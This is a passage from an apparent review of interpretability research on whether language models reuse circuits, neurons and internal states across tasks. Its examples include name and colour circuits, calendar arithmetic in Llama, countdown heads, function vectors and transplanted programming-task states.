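An early case study used a simple task of predicting a name. In one prompt, Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at school, and the next sentence begins "Robert gave a ring to". The next word should be "Matthew". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same three-step circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium.

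1. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to write a signal against attending to the repeated name.
3. Mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Matthew". One "negative" mover head does the opposite, attending to "Robert" and making it less likely.

Merullo and colleagues then studied a task with no obvious linguistic connection to this one. The prompt contains one solved example, then a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the pencil's colour. To find the circuit, they used path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and lets the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. They began with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards.

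The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25 (78%). Both detect a repeated word and use largely the same mover heads to copy the answer. They differ in the middle step. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads direct the movers' attention toward particular words, while the inhibition heads in the name task steer it away from them.

GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time, although it always chose one of the three colours on the list. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. To correct this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

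That jump in accuracy is weaker evidence than the behaviour of the ordinary mover heads, because the researchers had to know the answer to decide where the repaired heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours largely gives the answer away. Repairing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. After the repair, the ordinary mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as their role in the name task predicts. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, but GPT-2 medium supplies this routine with a bad input in the colour task.

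### Adding months in base ten

Numbers offer a better chance of finding reuse because many tasks involve them. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2", in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights. They trained an SAE on the vectors that one such head reads and found features for a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "February" and "second". A linear probe trained to read the last digit from numerals also gave the right value for 94 of 102 other items, such as months and letters.

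Counting forward by one might need only a list of successors, but counting forward by six requires some form of addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Language models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle (a later section discusses such codes), but Llama-3.1-8B does not find the answer by moving six steps around the circle of months.

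With offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of the time when it had to pass December. These errors already suggest that the model does not rotate around a circle, because a rotation would be no less accurate when passing December.

To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces of the residual stream that hold the starting month, the offset and the answer. Let $h_o$ be the residual stream on the original prompt and $h_c$ the stream on another prompt. They replaced $h_o$ with

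$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top} h_c - R^{\top} h_o),$$

where $R$ has $k$ columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. This copies $k$ dimensions from the other prompt and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusted $R$, with the model's own weights frozen, until the swap had the effect that the hypothesis predicted. For the starting month, for example, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Eight of the stream's 4,096 dimensions were enough for months and weekdays, and at most 16 for hours and plain addition.

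Just before the MLP block in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, the team could replace the starting month without changing the offset in 93.4% of test cases, and the offset without changing the month in 97.5%. Immediately after the block, the success rate for replacing the month was about 80 percentage points lower, but the team could now replace the whole answer in 85.2% of cases, so the block evidently combines the two inputs. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums led to the same layer, although the two inputs were harder to separate in plain sums, with success rates of 62% and 64%.

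A trained subspace is not strong evidence by itself, because it is found by searching for any direction that produces the desired output. Feucht and colleagues therefore copied states between tasks, which none of the subspaces had been trained for. They combined the two tasks' answer subspaces and patched from each task into the other.

If the model uses the same mechanism for plain sums and calendar questions, inserting its state from "6+8=" into any question about months should make it answer "February", because 14 wraps around to month 2. At layer 18, this intervention produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, for weekdays and for hours. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

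In the other direction, patching the state from "six months after August" into any plain sum should make the model produce 14. With month questions, this worked in more than 60% of cases, counting those in which the model wrote 114 instead. The patch never made the name of a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so at this layer the model had not yet reduced 15 to 3. Patching from questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", also produced the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of cases. Many of the model's mistakes therefore come after the addition, when it turns a large sum into a month.

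Weekdays fit the pattern less well. Patching from weekday questions gave sums that were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5, whereas a different intervention worked best with Saturday as 0. The two schemes agree about Saturday if the model keeps only the last digit, since counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10. But 5 is Monday in the first scheme and Thursday in the second. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

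### One sum on several circles

The model stores the sum as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the phase

$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T},$$

with whole turns dropped. The table compares 14 with two numbers that a model might confuse with it.

| Period | Phase of 14 | Phase of 13 | Phase of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 0° |
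| 5 | 288° | 216° | 288° |
| 10 | 144° | 108° | 144° |
| 20 | 252° | 234° | 72° |

Each circle separates some numbers well and others poorly. On the circle of period 20, 13 and 14 are only 18 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn one into the other. On the circle of period 2 they are opposite each other, but 14 coincides with every other even number. The circles of period 5 and 10 separate 14 from nearby even numbers such as 12. The numbers 4 and 14 coincide on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, but they are opposite each other on the circle of period 20.

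Suppose a later layer scores each candidate answer by taking the cosine of the angle between the candidate's phase and the stored phase on each circle, then adding the cosines. With period 20 alone, 14 scores 1 and 13 scores 0.95, nearly a tie. With all four circles, 14 scores 4, 13 scores 1.07 and 4 scores 2. The number 34 still ties with 14 because they differ by exactly 20, so larger sums need longer periods. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work that reports a similar division, in which slow waves carry the approximate size of an answer and fast waves carry its remainders.

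Feucht and colleagues found these circles by training linear probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum's phase for every period up to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. All of them divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same phase on every circle, which would explain why the patched model sometimes wrote 114. The team suggests that calendar questions never require the model to represent the hundreds.

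Probes can find information that a model does not use, so the team tested whether they could use the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. The team set the phases at layer 18 to those of 6, expecting the answer to change to "June". Averaged over prompts, the steered answers followed the target for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes were trained only on plain sums. But the team had to make the new circles ten times larger than the model's own, and the results for single prompts were noisy. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". The circles clearly influence the answer, but probably do not determine it by themselves.

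### The neurons that add

Next, Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They measured how much of each neuron's output direction lies inside the answer subspace, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random direction would score about 0.06 for a 16-dimensional subspace. For plain addition, 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the neurons in the block) scored above 0.4, a threshold the team chose by eye. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these are among the 28.

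The team then set either the 28 neurons or all the others in the block to zero. The table gives percentage accuracy, with offsets limited to one cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons removed | All others in the block removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |
| Plain addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |

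Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the thousands of others, but not to chance, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Keeping only the 28 caused errors mainly when both numbers were large, so some of the neurons left out of the 28 probably have long periods.

The activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with one of the six periods as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the circle with that same period. Neurons with different periods write at right angles to each other, so the groups barely interfere. Within a group, each neuron adds a vector in its own direction on the circle, with a length set by its activation, and the vectors add up to one that points to the right phase. The group for period 2 has two neurons, one for even sums and one for odd sums. Removing both made the model give more probability to neighbouring answers of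 the wrong parity.

The addition-table latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku looked quite different, and the form of the neurons may partly explain why. Ameisen and colleagues' argument that a single step cannot detect a sum applies to units that add their inputs before a threshold. A neuron in Llama's MLP blocks takes two readings of the residual stream, passes one through a smooth threshold and multiplies it by the other. Products are what adding angles requires, since

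$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model uses this multiplication. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the offset. For example, one neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five.

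Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Then they took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied these shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

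Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shared circuit in the wrong state, not from separate circuits. But their repair copied last-token activations from a successful run on the same problem, and the answer was already readable in those activations. The repair may therefore have only supplied the answer. It does show that the later layers can use the same neurons' output in every format, but the steps that produce that output could still differ between formats.

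### Counting down to the end

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, started with one narrow task and then searched ordinary text for others that use the same mechanism. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set length and last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Almost every sentence had exactly the right length for targets of up to ten words, and the typical error was still under four words for a target of 24.

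The team took pairs of prompts that required the same final word, "telescope", but different sentence lengths, such as 8 and 12 words. They let the model write the first seven words of the longer sentence, then patched in the state from the shorter prompt at the token "-word", which follows the number. If that state carries the target length, the model should end the sentence with "telescope" as the eighth word. Patching from about layer 4 made "telescope" much more likely, but patching after layer 18 had almost no effect. The model must therefore have passed the length to later tokens by layer 18.

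Only attention heads can carry this information from one token to another, so the team measured how much each head in layer 18 carried forward from "-word". Just three heads carried a noticeable amount. One was strongest early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end. Their combined output grew smoothly and peaked just before the target length.

The heads compare the target length, stored in a key, with the current position, stored in a query. A curved code makes this comparison possible by representing both as points on an arc. The attention score is a product of query and key, so it depends on the cosine of the angle between the two points and is largest when they match. If the model stored the length and position as plain numbers $L$ and $p$, the score $p \times L$ would keep growing after $p$ had passed $L$ and would not mark the end.

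Dunefsky and colleagues found that the keys for different lengths lie along a curve, and the queries for different positions lie along a similar one. For two of the heads, queries and keys match most closely when position and length are roughly equal. The head that is active early has a shifted curve, so its queries match keys for longer lengths. The similarity also rises again slightly far from the match. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes the same ripple in the line-breaking mechanism of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two models from different companies thus seem to have learned the same geometry.

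The model also uses target lengths that aren't stated in the prompt. The team gave it two random strings of equal length in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), followed by a third to finish. When they replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at nearly the shorter length. The keys at the ends of base64 strings, at the ends of DNA sequences and at "-word" also resembled one another. When the team matched each length in one kind of prompt to the length in another kind with the most similar key, the matched lengths were almost proportional.

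To find further uses, they built a probe by averaging the output of layer 18's attention when a sentence was one or two words from its end. They ran it on 10,000 passages of varied text and 5,000 conversations. It gave high readings towards the end of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, runs of coin tosses and the cells of text tables. Tweets have a maximum length that the news article never mentions, so the model must first identify the text as a tweet.

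The evidence is much stronger for some of these examples than for others. When the team changed the stored length for sentences and base64 strings, the predicted ending changed too. For tweets and tables, the only evidence is a high reading from a probe, which reads the output of every head in the layer, not just the three that count down. The team also chose the examples by hand after Claude Opus 4.6 had labelled the candidates. They do not report removing the three heads in any task, which would be the obvious way to test whether tweets and tables depend on them.

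### How far these mechanisms behave like subroutines

Llama's adder has the best evidence of reuse. The same neurons matter for four tasks, and a sum taken from one task works in another. It also comes close to passing the test of composition, because a month question produces a sum that a later step turns into a month. The later step can do the same with a sum taken from a plain addition. Feucht and colleagues did not determine how this step works, and it often fails on large sums, so the answer can be wrong even when the adder's sum is right.

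The numbers also separate well, since the team could change the starting month and keep the offset. Moving an operation is harder. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied heads that looked like good candidates in three models with seven to eight billion weights. In one model, removing a head impaired arithmetic with clock times, and restoring its normal activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But copying the head's state from an addition into a subtraction did not make the model add instead of subtract. The score of the addition's answer rose, but it rose even more when the copied state came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. None of the heads tested this way transferred its operation cleanly. The tests covered only about half of the planned combinations of model and task and left out MLP blocks, where Llama's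 adder is. Still, they show why a successful transplant between tasks is much stronger evidence than removal and repair within one task.

It is more doubtful that shared neurons work the same way in every task. The 17 neurons that process the starting time and the offset separately do not do so in plain addition, where all 28 neurons mix the two inputs. Their output seems to keep its meaning even though they process the input differently. Naganna and colleagues labelled each shared neuron by the pattern it responds to, such as sums within a certain range. Only 53.9% of the addition neurons had exactly the same labels in symbols, word problems and code. The average over the four operations was 30.6%, although partial agreement was well above chance.

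A shared head can also change its effect on the components that read its output. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a list of facts about which links exist between three points and asked about one of the facts. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they then added a vector to an early layer so that the model treated the question as being about the second fact instead of the first, without changing the prompt. Both models switched to the answer for the second fact on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Two heads they tracked came to respond mainly to the second fact.

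The same change in an earlier head's output also had a different effect on a later head depending on which question was active. This fits the idea of one routine called with a different argument less well than the results above do. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated the effect separately for each question and used it to predict the later head's response to a new intervention. Using the estimate for the active question, instead of an average of the two, reduced the prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. In Gemma at least, a head's output alone is not enough to predict its effect on a later head. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that a head shared by different tasks may produce different outputs for each, although about 73% of the heads it identifies for a task recur, with the same outputs, when the prompting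 style changes.

Specificity is the least tested of the five properties. Feucht and colleagues did not report how removing the 28 neurons affects the model on text without numbers. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing arithmetic neurons left many other abilities comparatively unharmed. That is some evidence of specificity, but those were not the same 28 neurons. Gould and colleagues found that successor heads do other things besides producing the next item in a sequence. Whole heads and MLP blocks are also large enough to contain several mechanisms, and Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can share a block even if they use different features inside it.

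Most of these studies find reuse of a head, a group of neurons or a subspace, so they support the idea of modular computation but don't show that SAE latents are the modules. Gould and colleagues' last-digit features are a partial exception. The team had to average them over 100 SAE training runs, and on average only 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same most important latent.

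The cases are also weak evidence of how common reuse is, because researchers pursued them when they looked promising. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its strategy resembled that of the name task. The name circuit had much less in common with the circuits for comparing years and recalling capital cities. In tests on larger versions of GPT-2, the name and colour tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several XL heads did the same kind of copying in both tasks, even though different heads mattered most in each. A larger model may have room for several copies of a mechanism, and could then use the same method across tasks without reusing the same components.

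## Experiments that move and combine internal states

A programmer can call a subroutine from a new place in a program and combine it with others. To test whether parts of a network can be reused this way, researchers take an internal state from one setting, put it into another, and check whether the rest of the network can use it there. In one such test, they patched sums from plain addition into questions about months. Other experiments move a representation of the task itself, such as which function the model should compute.

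### Function vectors and task vectors

The first experiments of this kind used in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", a model continues with "dry". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether the model condenses the examples into one vector and then applies it to the new word. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy word and saved the residual stream at the final arrow from an intermediate layer. They then gave the model a new word without examples and patched in the saved vector. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10% to 20% without the patch. The vector could also override examples of a different task. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the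 vector came from the task of picking the first, one model gave the first item 78% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which left the model no task to infer, and then replaced one head's output at a time with its average on correct examples. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they summed the average outputs of the ten heads that helped most. Adding this "function vector" to the residual stream raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts without examples. The vector for the antonym task also worked in the middle of ordinary sentences.

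A function vector is more like the name of a subroutine than the subroutine itself. Adding it in late layers has little effect, which suggests that it selects a computation for later layers to carry out. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that such a vector acts like a single representative example. The vector also depends on how the user presents the task. According to *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), instructions and examples for the same task produce function vectors through different, partly overlapping sets of attention heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that effective vectors tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer.

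Todd and colleagues also tried to compose tasks by arithmetic. To get the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}} .$$

With this vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task and 32% for the model with ten examples in its prompt. But across eight such combinations, accuracy ranged from 95% for capitalising the first letter of the last word to 6% for translating the last word into French. The model translated the last word correctly 45% of the time when given examples, but only 16% of the time with a vector extracted directly from such examples, so most of the drop from 45% to 6% came before any vectors were added.

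### Separating a program's function from its language

Most of these tasks have one-word answers. Christensen and colleagues set a harder test, in which the model has to write a whole program that runs correctly. They start from the Factored World Hypothesis of Shai and colleagues, that transformers tend to represent independent factors separately. A programming task has a function $f$ (what the program computes), a language $\lambda$ and a strategy $s$ (here, recursion or iteration). The proposal is that the model's state is roughly a sum,

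$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s),$$

where $Z_0$ is common to all tasks.

Suppose we want to change a request for the sum of a number's digits in Rust into a request for their product. We can take the states for two Java prompts with the same strategy and subtract one from the other:

$$Z(\text{product}, \text{Java}, s) - Z(\text{sum}, \text{Java}, s) \approx Z_F(\text{product}) - Z_F(\text{sum}).$$

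The common, Java and strategy parts all cancel. The remainder doesn't depend on Java, so adding it to the Rust state should give the state for the product in Rust.

The cancellation could fail if the model also had a term $I(f, \lambda)$ that depended on function and language together. The subtraction would then leave $I(\text{product}, \text{Java}) - I(\text{sum}, \text{Java})$, which might not be the change that Rust requires. Success in a new language is therefore evidence for the additive model. The team averaged the difference over several languages, excluding the one they were about to edit.

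They also had to find where the model stores $Z$. Every prompt consisted of a task description followed by a suffix, which was a formatting instruction with the same wording each time. Once the model had read the whole prompt, the team blocked all attention to the description, so the model had to write its program from the keys and values stored at the suffix.

This screen covered 26 models on 31 tasks in ten programming languages, 310 problems in all. A program passed only if it gave the right answer on six test inputs. The best coding models kept much of their accuracy without the description, as if they had compiled it into the suffix. But these models also tended to be newer, and to have recurrent memory or layers that attend only to nearby tokens. Such designs encourage a model to carry information forward, so the screen can't separate the effect of coding skill from that of architecture.

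### Transport, installation and composition

For the main experiments, Christensen and colleagues chose the three models that did best in the screen: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent network that has to carry everything forward in its state, and Pythia-6.9B, a control with little training on code. The programs computed one of four functions of a number's digits, such as their sum or product. The team ran three tests:

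1. *Transport*: the prompt specifies a function and a language, and an edit changes one of them.
2. *Installation*: the prompt leaves one of them out, and an edit supplies it.
3. *Composition*: the prompt leaves out both, and two separately estimated edits supply them.

In one composition test, the team estimated an edit for a function from prompts that excluded Haskell, and an edit for Haskell from prompts that excluded that function. Adding both edits made the model write the function in Haskell. The team never used Python as the target language, because the models write Python by default.

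In all four models other than Pythia, function and language edits estimated in other contexts generally had most of the effect of edits estimated in the target context. Combining function and language edits also worked well, but adding a third edit for strategy was much harder. Pythia showed no comparable effect, so the method does not work on every language model, though Pythia might have failed simply because it writes code badly. Control edits included random changes of the same size and changes toward a wrong value.

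The test cases were favourable because the team had selected models and tasks that still worked without the description. The prompts also had nearly identical wording, so an edit might only have swapped one phrase for another. When the team varied the wording, most edits still worked, though less often. On Mistral-Small-3.2, the same edits at the suffix largely failed. That model may have a reusable state somewhere else, or it may not have one.

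A further experiment makes it less likely that the state only summarizes the request. The team showed each model a program in one language, then moved the resulting suffix state into a prompt that contained no program and asked for another language. Among states that had already supported a correct program, between 93% and 100% produced a correct program in the new language, depending on the model. None of the prompts produced one without a transplant.

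A training experiment also provides evidence without editing the models' internal states. After training on nine Python examples of one invented algorithm, the more capable models could write it in several other languages, while Pythia could write it only in Python.

### Where the parts stop adding up

Strategy is hard to separate from programming language because the usual way to repeat a step depends on the language. When Christensen and colleagues took an "iterative" state from Haskell and added it to a Java prompt, Gemma-4-31B wrote valid Java that approached the problem much as a Haskell programmer would. The model wrote a different program when asked in words for iteration in Java. The strategy edit therefore carried some information about its original language, and subtraction does not remove this kind of joint term.

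Averaging exposed a similar problem with one function, which adds 1 to every digit before summing them. In Gemma-4-31B, a state from a single example language gave a correct program in 42 of 50 trials, but the average state over example languages gave the plain digit sum in all ten target languages. If the additive model were exact, averaging would mix the language parts and leave the function part intact. The other three models kept the step of adding 1 in at least nine of ten target languages.

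The team also tested "modifiers", such as squaring or doubling a result. They estimated each modifier from other functions, languages and wordings, then added it to a new function in 160 trials per model. The modified program was correct in 111 trials for RWKV, 88 for Qwen, 71 for the smaller Gemma and 48 for the larger one. None of the control edits succeeded. In 48 of RWKV's 49 failures, the program contained the modification but applied it wrongly, so the information was apparently transferred but the later computation used it incorrectly.

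As the state was moved gradually from one function's to another's, the output switched sharply between the functions rather than blending the two programs. More of the programs were invalid near the switch. So the states add up only approximately, and whatever uses them responds nonlinearly.

These edits change keys and values at many layers and positions at once. They are good evidence that a dense state contains reusable parts that combine roughly by addition. But Christensen and colleagues did not use a dictionary of sparse latents, so their results don't show that any single latent represents "digit sum" or "Haskell". The results also don't identify the circuit that reads the state and turns it into code.

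### A synthetic model of functions and languages

The artificial mixture of three functions and eight languages, mentioned earlier, was designed to test what kind of training produces such states. Each function generates a string of 0s, 1s and 2s with its own statistics. For example, one function usually produces two random digits followed by their sum modulo 3. The language then turns each digit into a token, which is common to all languages 80% of the time and specific to that language 20% of the time. Runs of blank tokens, which carry no information about the function or the language, serve as the suffix.

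The team masked a 36-token description and edited the four blanks after it. In this test, composition succeeded in 99% of trials for the model with the eight-token window and 9% for the model with full attention, although both models had come within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss. Guessing without any knowledge of the function or language would succeed about 3% of the time.

The second model's failure is weak evidence about whether its representations are separable. Even when the prompt specified the right function and language, this model passed only 8% of the tests once the team masked the description. Its predictions then implied a probability of about one third for the target function, which is chance among three. It had stored almost nothing at the blanks, so an edit had little to change. The first model also had eight layers and the second four, so attention may not be the only cause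 of the second model's failure.

### Passing on an answer or computing with it

A transplanted state can change a network's answer because it holds an intermediate result that the rest of the network uses, or because it already holds the finished answer. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, call the first case recombination and the second relay, and choose transplants for which the two would produce different answers.

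In one of their examples, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The question for both texts is where the football is. The researchers take the message about the football from the second text and insert it while the network processes the first. If the message has no effect, the network answers "room". If it carries the answer itself, the network answers "kitchen". If it carries Bill's name, which the network then looks up in the first text, the network answers "hospital".

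He and Wu built a small language model with separate modules for who holds each object and where each person is. The modules could communicate only through a shared channel. Across four trained versions, transplanting a message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, against 0.4% without the transplant. The message changed what the second module looked up. When He and Wu restored that module's original memory queries, the original output returned in all but one case.

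The same architecture can also learn to relay. Two further models differed only in their training data, but one relayed in 511 of 512 cases and the other recombined in all 512. Both answered accurately, both failed when the researchers cut the channel, and both gave identical results under an ordinary patch, for which relay and recombination predict the same answer. Ablation can also mislead. In two models with a second route between modules, removing the workspace made only 22 and 6 of 512 answers wrong, but transplants through it still produced 76 and 134 recombined answers.

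The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. Transplanting a name that a later step looks up in a table raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

This distinction affects how much the earlier transplants show. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California in the question about Dallas, the new latents came from a prompt about Oakland, whose answer was already "Sacramento". Relay and recombination would therefore both produce "Sacramento", although relay is less likely because only the latents for California were moved. The patch from "6+8=" into a question about months is a cleaner test, because relay would produce "14" and recombination would produce "February". Moving a function between programming languages is also a good test, since relay would produce a program in the wrong language.

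Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another way to rule out relay, which is to make the same edit in several tasks. To find directions to edit, the team behind the accompanying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimated the residual stream direction that makes the model more likely to write each vocabulary token now or later, averaging over a thousand prompts. They could then swap the strengths of two directions without changing the rest of the activation.

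Swapping Claude's internal representation of "France" for that of "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". No single answer fits all four questions, so several later computations must use the same representation of the country. Each edit involves only two directions per layer, so it is closer to the idea of a feature as a unit than Christensen and colleagues' edits are. But the directions come from the model's output vocabulary rather than a sparse autoencoder, and the basic method misses concepts that take more than one token to write.

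Some tasks that depend on a fact do not use this shared representation. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in this representation. Asked to name the language, Claude said French, and asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude did so in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in some other form, which the edit did not change.

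## Comparing circuits across many tasks and models

To find out how common reuse is, researchers need to apply the same measures to every task on a fixed list. Li and Subramani did this for five models and six tasks, using 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task that Merullo and colleagues also used, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark. The models were Qwen3-4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B.

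### Scoring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani paired each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer. They estimated how much each unit contributes to the difference and kept the top 10% of units as the circuit for that example. They did this with two scoring methods. EAP-IG multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient averaged over five points between the two prompts. RelP uses a single gradient, computed through a copy of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear ones.

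The task circuit $S_P$ contains every unit that appears in at least $P$ percent of the example circuits $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of an example circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

A hypothetical model has 100 units, so each example circuit has ten. Units 1 to 6 appear in the circuit for every example of task $A$, and the other four units in each circuit appear in no other example's circuit. At $P = 50\%$, the task circuit is units 1 to 6, and reuse is 60%.

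The Jaccard index measures how much two task circuits overlap. It is the number of units they share divided by the number of units in at least one of them. If the circuit for task $A$ is units 1 to 6 and the circuit for task $B$ is units 4 to 9, they share three of nine units, so the index is 0.33.

The specificity gap uses accuracy instead. As before, it is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

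### Components and neurons

The table gives the main results at $P = 50\%$. The gaps are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over tasks and models.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Gap, setting units to zero | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Gap, setting units to their average | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

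Different examples of a task mostly rely on the same attention heads and MLP blocks, but removing another task's components does about as much damage as removing the task's own. By contrast, few neurons recur in half of a task's examples, but those that do matter much more to that task than to the others.

The choice of unit partly explains the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and 26 of them are MLP blocks. EAP-IG ranks these blocks so highly that the addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads, and the other tasks' circuits are nearly the same. Removing 24 of the 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin performance on any task, so a gap near zero was almost inevitable. The control should remove a random set of the same size and type, but only two MLP blocks are left to choose from. RelP selects more heads, but removing its component circuits lowers accuracy by only about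 11% of baseline more than removing random components does, which limits how large the gap could be.

The neuron result is harder to dismiss. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions has only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons, yet removing it reduces accuracy on them to roughly chance. Removing another task's circuit, which is usually far larger, reduces accuracy on these questions by about 30%. Size may exaggerate the gap for the colour questions, because their circuit has about 6,900 neurons, more than twice as many as any other.

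These 170 neurons may encode little scientific knowledge. The corrupted prompts for the multiple-choice tasks only reorder the answers, so the method favours neurons that help pick the right letter.

Neuron circuits for different tasks have a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, where it is 0.35 to 0.56. But the index is a poor measure when circuits differ greatly in size. Even if the colour circuit contained every neuron in the hard-science circuit, their index would be only about 0.025. Li and Subramani's counts for Gemma 2 2B imply that the circuits for the four tasks other than science contain, on average, at least a fifth of the hard-science neurons, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would contain about 1%. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit would be better for finding subroutines, since a subroutine's circuit may lie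 entirely inside a larger one.

### Circuits made of latents

Latents might combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, using a separate SAE with about 16,000 latents for the residual stream after each layer. They call the results preliminary because they tested only one model.

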